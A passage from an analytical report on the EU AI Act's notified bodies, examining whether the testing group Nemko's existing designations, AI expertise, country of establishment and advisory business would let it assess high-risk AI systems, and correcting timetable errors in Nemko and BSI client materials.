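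Team-NB was still uneasy after the Parliament and Council reached their political agreement on the Omnibus, commenting that applying the AI Act fully to medical devices might make a completely new designation of its members "unavoidable". The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, has warned that exemptions from the AI Act in a planned reform of the medical device rules could create new risks for patients. Such exemptions would presumably also leave notified bodies with fewer AI systems to assess.

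### Nemko Digital's article on the delays

Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Notified Bodies*, an article for clients dated 26 December 2025, presents the shortage as a reason to prepare early. The concern is reasonable, but the article misstates both the timetable and the role of notified bodies.

The article dates the start of the high-risk requirements to August 2025, more than four months before it was published. None of these requirements was due until August 2026, even before the Omnibus postponed them. The rules on notified bodies did begin to apply in August 2025, which may explain the mistake. A client who believed the article would have thought it was already breaking the law.

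The provider affixes the CE marking, even when a notified body has issued a certificate, so the article is also wrong to claim that products cannot legally be sold without "a CE marking from a Notified Body". Hiring tools and exam scorers never need a notified body, so a shortage of notified bodies cannot delay them.

BSI has made a similar mistake. *EN 18286*, a set of its webinar slides from July 2026 (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), states that "any provider or deployer" of high-risk AI will need a third-party assessment. That is wrong for most of these providers and for deployers in general. BSI hopes to sell these assessments, and according to Overtoom, so does Nemko. If either of them tells a company that it needs a notified body, the company should check Article 43 first.

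The advice in Nemko Digital's article to contact notified bodies early still makes sense for makers of biometric systems and of products that need an outside assessment. They should ask whether the body has an AI Act designation or can use the transitional power, and which Annex XIV codes it has applied for. The article does not mention an application by Nemko.

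## Whether Nemko's existing roles carry over to the AI Act

Nemko has said at least twice that it is becoming a notified body under the AI Act. It has not said which of its companies would hold the status, which country would grant it or which types of AI system it would cover. It doesn't seem to have announced an application either, though it may have filed one, since authorities don't usually publish applications.

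Nemko at first planned to wait for a clearer process before seeking accreditation as a laboratory for AI standards. In a webinar held before late April 2025, an attendee asked when Nemko intended to become accredited. According to Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark Webinar Transcript*, Stuart Beck, who heads certification for the Nemko group, replied that the standards were changing quickly and that regulators were still developing their notification procedures. He said Nemko would seek the necessary accreditations "as soon as we have a clear roadmap".

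Nemko Digital's *AI Trust Mark in Practice* (2025), a report on another webinar, says that by 20 November 2025 Nemko was "in the process of becoming a Notified Body". In April 2026, according to Nemko Digital's transcript, Overtoom described the plan in three ways within about three minutes, saying Nemko was "becoming a notified body", "busy with that" and "looking also at this". The first suggests an application in progress, while the last could describe a company that is still deciding. These were spoken answers to live questions, so the differences may mean little.

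The missing company name matters more because Article 31 requires a notified body to have legal personality and be established under the law of a member state. A specific Nemko company, rather than the group, would therefore have to apply.

Nemko has done this kind of work for decades, which counts in its favour. In its December 2025 article on notified bodies, Nemko Digital called organisations with deep experience of older product rules "uniquely positioned" to navigate the process. How much that experience helps depends on which products Nemko assesses, what its staff know about AI, where it applies to become a notified body and how independent it is of its clients.

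### The products Nemko already assesses

Nemko's *Accreditations* lists three notified bodies in the group: Nemko Scandinavia AS in Norway (number 0470), Nemko Spa in Italy (2051) and Nemko North America Inc. (1622). It also names four laws, but not which of them each company covers. Each body's official scope is in NANDO, the Commission's database of notified bodies.

| Law on Nemko's list | In Section A of Annex I? | Likely AI Act work |
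|---|---|---|
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres (ATEX) | Yes | Safety equipment that uses AI |
| Radio equipment | Yes | Little, because of Article 6(1c) |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | No | None |
| Construction products | No | None |

Being covered by either of the last two laws does not make a product's AI high-risk. For example, a building's fire alarm might use AI to tell smoke from steam. Fire alarms are construction products and usually need a certificate from a notified body, but the law on construction products is not in Annex I.

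Of Nemko's existing roles, ATEX is the best match for the AI Act. Suppose a manufacturer sells a controller to chemical plants that reads gas sensors and cuts the power to nearby equipment when its AI model detects a dangerous leak. The ATEX Directive covers such safety devices, and electrical equipment for the more hazardous areas needs a type examination by a notified body. The AI performs a safety function in a product that needs an outside assessment, so it is high-risk under the AI Act. From August 2028, that assessment will have to cover the AI as well as the hardware.

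Nemko is well equipped to assess the hardware. Norwegian Accreditation's *Accreditation scope for PROD 001* covers type examination of ATEX equipment for mines, gas and dust. It also covers verification of single units and two kinds of check on the manufacturer's quality assurance.

The same manufacturer might make a simpler controller for areas where explosive gas is unlikely. The directive allows the manufacturer to assess equipment in that category itself, so the AI in the simpler version would not be high-risk under Annex I.

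Radio equipment is a much bigger market, but little of it will lead to AI assessments. Manufacturers can always assess a radio device's electrical safety and electromagnetic interference themselves. They need a notified body only if they have not fully applied harmonised standards for the device's use of the radio spectrum or for some additional requirements, such as privacy.

Article 6(1c), the Omnibus's exception for products that need an outside assessment only because of spectrum or interference, excludes most of the remaining cases. For example, if a wireless headset filters out background noise with AI and uses a new radio technique that no harmonised standard covers, the manufacturer needs a notified body to examine the radio. Nemko could do that, but it would have nothing to assess under the AI Act.

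A baby monitor that warns parents when a child climbs out of the cot is a harder case. If the manufacturer has not fully applied the privacy standard, it needs a notified body for privacy reasons rather than for spectrum or interference. Article 6(1c) does not seem to exclude the product, so its AI could be high-risk if the warning counts as a safety function. Nemko's Norwegian accreditation covers the requirements on privacy, network protection, fraud and access to emergency services. But a manufacturer could avoid outside assessment by fully applying the radio standards and, once they exist, the AI standards, so there may never be many such cases.

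Nemko's list also has large gaps, because its four laws don't cover biometric systems, which have their own route to a notified body, or medical devices, where AI is already common. Nemko's *Medical Device Certification* still advertises certificates under the Medical Device Directive, which a new regulation replaced in 2021. Team-NB's *Member list* (2026) does not include Nemko, and the only Norwegian body on it is DNV Product Assurance. The member list is not an official register, but together with Nemko's own list it suggests that Nemko has no current role in medical devices.

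Toys are a smaller gap and perhaps an easier one to fill. Nemko does not list the toy safety law, which is in Section A, among the laws for which it is a notified body, but its Norwegian accreditation covers that law.

### Whether Nemko has the AI expertise

A notified body may outsource some tasks, but under Article 31 its own staff must know enough about AI systems and their data to judge the results.

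Assessing the AI in the gas controller differs from Nemko's traditional work. An ATEX engineer knows how to check that the device cannot ignite the gas it detects. To assess the AI, someone also has to find out whether the training data contained enough real leaks, how often the model misses one, and whether it still works in cold or humid air. Real leaks are rare, so the manufacturer may have simulated most of its examples, and the assessor would then need to judge whether the simulations were realistic.

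Nemko's Norwegian accreditation does not yet demonstrate such skills. As of March 2026, its scope included no AI scheme. The closest entries concerned cybersecurity, including a Nemko scheme for connected devices. Nemko may have extended the scope since.

The accreditation also belongs to Nemko Group AS, whereas Nemko lists Nemko Scandinavia AS as the holder of number 0470. A reorganisation may explain the difference, but a company would need its own accreditation certificate to get the shorter objection period.

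The Dutch Accreditation Council has accredited DEKRA and BSI for biometrics, which puts them ahead of Nemko. The roadmap Beck was waiting for therefore seems to have existed in at least one country by March 2026. But a month later, Overtoom's answer on accreditation was still "not at the moment yet".

Nemko offers certification to ISO/IEC 42001, according to its *Status of means for controlling AI* (2025). The article doesn't mention accreditation for this service, and Nemko's general list includes management system certification without naming the standards covered. By contrast, BSI's *Building trust in AI* (2025) states that the Dutch council has accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001. Such accreditation would help Nemko show that it can audit a provider's procedures, but not that it can evaluate a model or a dataset.

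The group employs people who know about AI, mostly at Nemko Digital. Mónica Fernández Peñalver has a master's degree in AI and worked on bias before joining, and Alicja Halbryt, a consultant there, has contributed to the European AI standards. Beck described the AI Trust Mark as a merger of the group's "conformity assessment culture" with Nemko Digital's technical expertise. Nemko could build a notified body by combining the two in the same way.

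Nemko would have to do more as a notified body than it does for the mark, because a notified body sometimes has to test a system itself. Nemko Digital's separate testing service may provide some of the necessary skills, but Nemko would still have to prove to an authority that it has them.

### Which country could designate Nemko

Nemko Group AS would have to apply in Norway, which belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not the EU. EU product laws apply in Norway once a joint committee has added them to the EEA Agreement and Norway has put them into its own law. This is why a Norwegian company can be a notified body for radio equipment.

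The AI Act has to go through the same process. On 30 June 2025, Norway's digitalisation ministry began consulting on a law that would make the Act Norwegian law, according to *Høringssvar* (2025), the trade association TEK Norge's response to the consultation. It is unclear whether the joint committee has added the Act to the EEA Agreement. The committee also has to add the Omnibus, which contains the single application procedure and the January 2028 deadline. Until all this is done, a Norwegian designation would probably have no effect in the EU.

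It is also unclear which Norwegian authority would handle an application. The ministry expects Nkom, the communications authority, to coordinate market surveillance, according to the consultation response from Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet, the labour and welfare directorate. But that means checking AI systems already on sale, not approving the bodies that certify them. Norwegian Accreditation would be a sensible choice for assessing applicants, and it already knows Nemko.

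Italy looks like the simpler option. Nemko Spa is established in an EU member state and is already a notified body, so it does not have to wait for the EEA. Italy's AI law of September 2025 makes AgID, the government's digital agency, responsible for assessing and notifying such bodies. Nemko Spa could serve clients from any country, but it would need AI specialists, and Nemko's are mostly in Amsterdam.

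The Netherlands has the specialists and an accreditation council that has already dealt with two applicants for biometrics, but Nemko's AI team there belongs to Nemko Digital, which sells advice. Nemko could set up a separate Dutch company for assessments, but that company would have no existing designation, so it could not use the shortcuts for bodies that have one.

Nemko North America is the least likely candidate. Article 39 allows bodies from outside the EU to do the work of notified bodies only if their country has an agreement with the EU, and that agreement would have to cover the AI Act.

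### Whether Nemko would be independent

Independence may be the hardest requirement for Nemko to meet. Article 31(4) requires a notified body to be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, that provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system.

Article 31(5) bars a notified body, its top-level management and the staff who carry out assessments from being directly involved in the design, development, marketing or use of high-risk AI systems, and from representing companies that are. They also may not do anything else that might conflict with their independence of judgement or integrity. This applies in particular to consultancy services.

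EU product laws often contain such a clause. The Cyber Resilience Act, in the copy published by Prighter, has a very similar one. Nemko's notified bodies have been subject to comparable rules for years, but the group had no dedicated AI advice business until 2024.

Overtoom said at the April 2026 webinar that "digital compliance advisory" made up a large part of Nemko Digital's work. If Nemko Digital itself applied for designation as a notified body, it would probably have to stop advising on high-risk AI.

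The group also sells advice and certification as a package. Nemko Digital's slides from June 2025 describe "Compliance as-a service", in which a client receives several months of expert feedback on subjects such as data governance and human oversight, and then the AI Trust Mark. In the accompanying webinar, Fernández Peñalver said that Nemko Digital could help with many of the criteria, "if not all". Selling both together is legal for a private mark, but a notified body could not sell the same package.

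According to a footnote in the slides, Nemko Group "remains as the conformity assessment body" for the mark, which suggests that one company advises and another certifies. But Nemko Digital did both for Samsung. Nemko would need to separate advice from certification much more clearly for the AI Act.

The maker of the gas controller might hire Nemko Digital in 2027 for a gap analysis and follow its advice on training data. A year later, an assessor at Nemko Spa might find that the data contain hardly any leaks in cold weather. Even a conscientious assessor might hesitate to refuse the certificate, because that would mean telling the client that another Nemko company had sold it bad advice.

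Testing groups usually reply that the adviser and the certifier are separate companies with their own staff and clients. The wording of Article 31(5) gives this some support, because it names the body, its top-level management and its assessment staff, but not sister companies. ISO/IEC 17065, the certification standard behind Nemko's Norwegian accreditation, also allows a certifier to have a related consultancy if it manages the risk to its impartiality and keeps the relevant staff apart.

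Nemko may not lose much business by separating its advisory clients from those it assesses. Nemko Digital could keep advising providers that assess their own systems, such as makers of hiring tools. It would mainly have to avoid clients with biometric systems or regulated products that another Nemko company might assess.

Separating the staff is harder. If Nemko Spa borrowed AI experts from Nemko Digital, it would probably be subcontracting part of the assessment, and Article 33 requires subcontractors to meet the requirements of Article 31 too. Nemko Digital could hardly meet them while selling advice on the same kind of system. Nemko would have to move some of its experts to the notified body permanently or hire new ones while other certifiers are looking for the same people.

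Separate companies can also share managers. Beck oversees all of the group's product certification bodies and has presented the AI Trust Mark in a webinar with Nemko Digital. Presenting a webinar is not consultancy, but an authority would want to know whether anyone who runs the notified body also has a say in the advice business or a bonus that depends on it. The Act does not define "top-level management", so it is uncertain how far up the group the ban applies.

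A similar question applies to sales staff. In December 2025, Nemko told companies interested in ISO/IEC 42001 certification to contact Overtoom. Six months earlier, it had also named Overtoom as the contact for its AI services, which include help with implementing that standard.

Finally, the Act sets no waiting period between advice and assessment. For management systems, the certification standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises a gap of at least two years as a way to reduce the conflict of interest when a company related to the certifier has advised the client. If an authority applied the same gap to AI systems, a manufacturer that bought advice from Nemko Digital in 2027 could not use a Nemko notified body until 2029. Anyone who might want Nemko to do the legally required assessment should therefore ask, before buying a gap analysis, whether buying it would disqualify Nemko.
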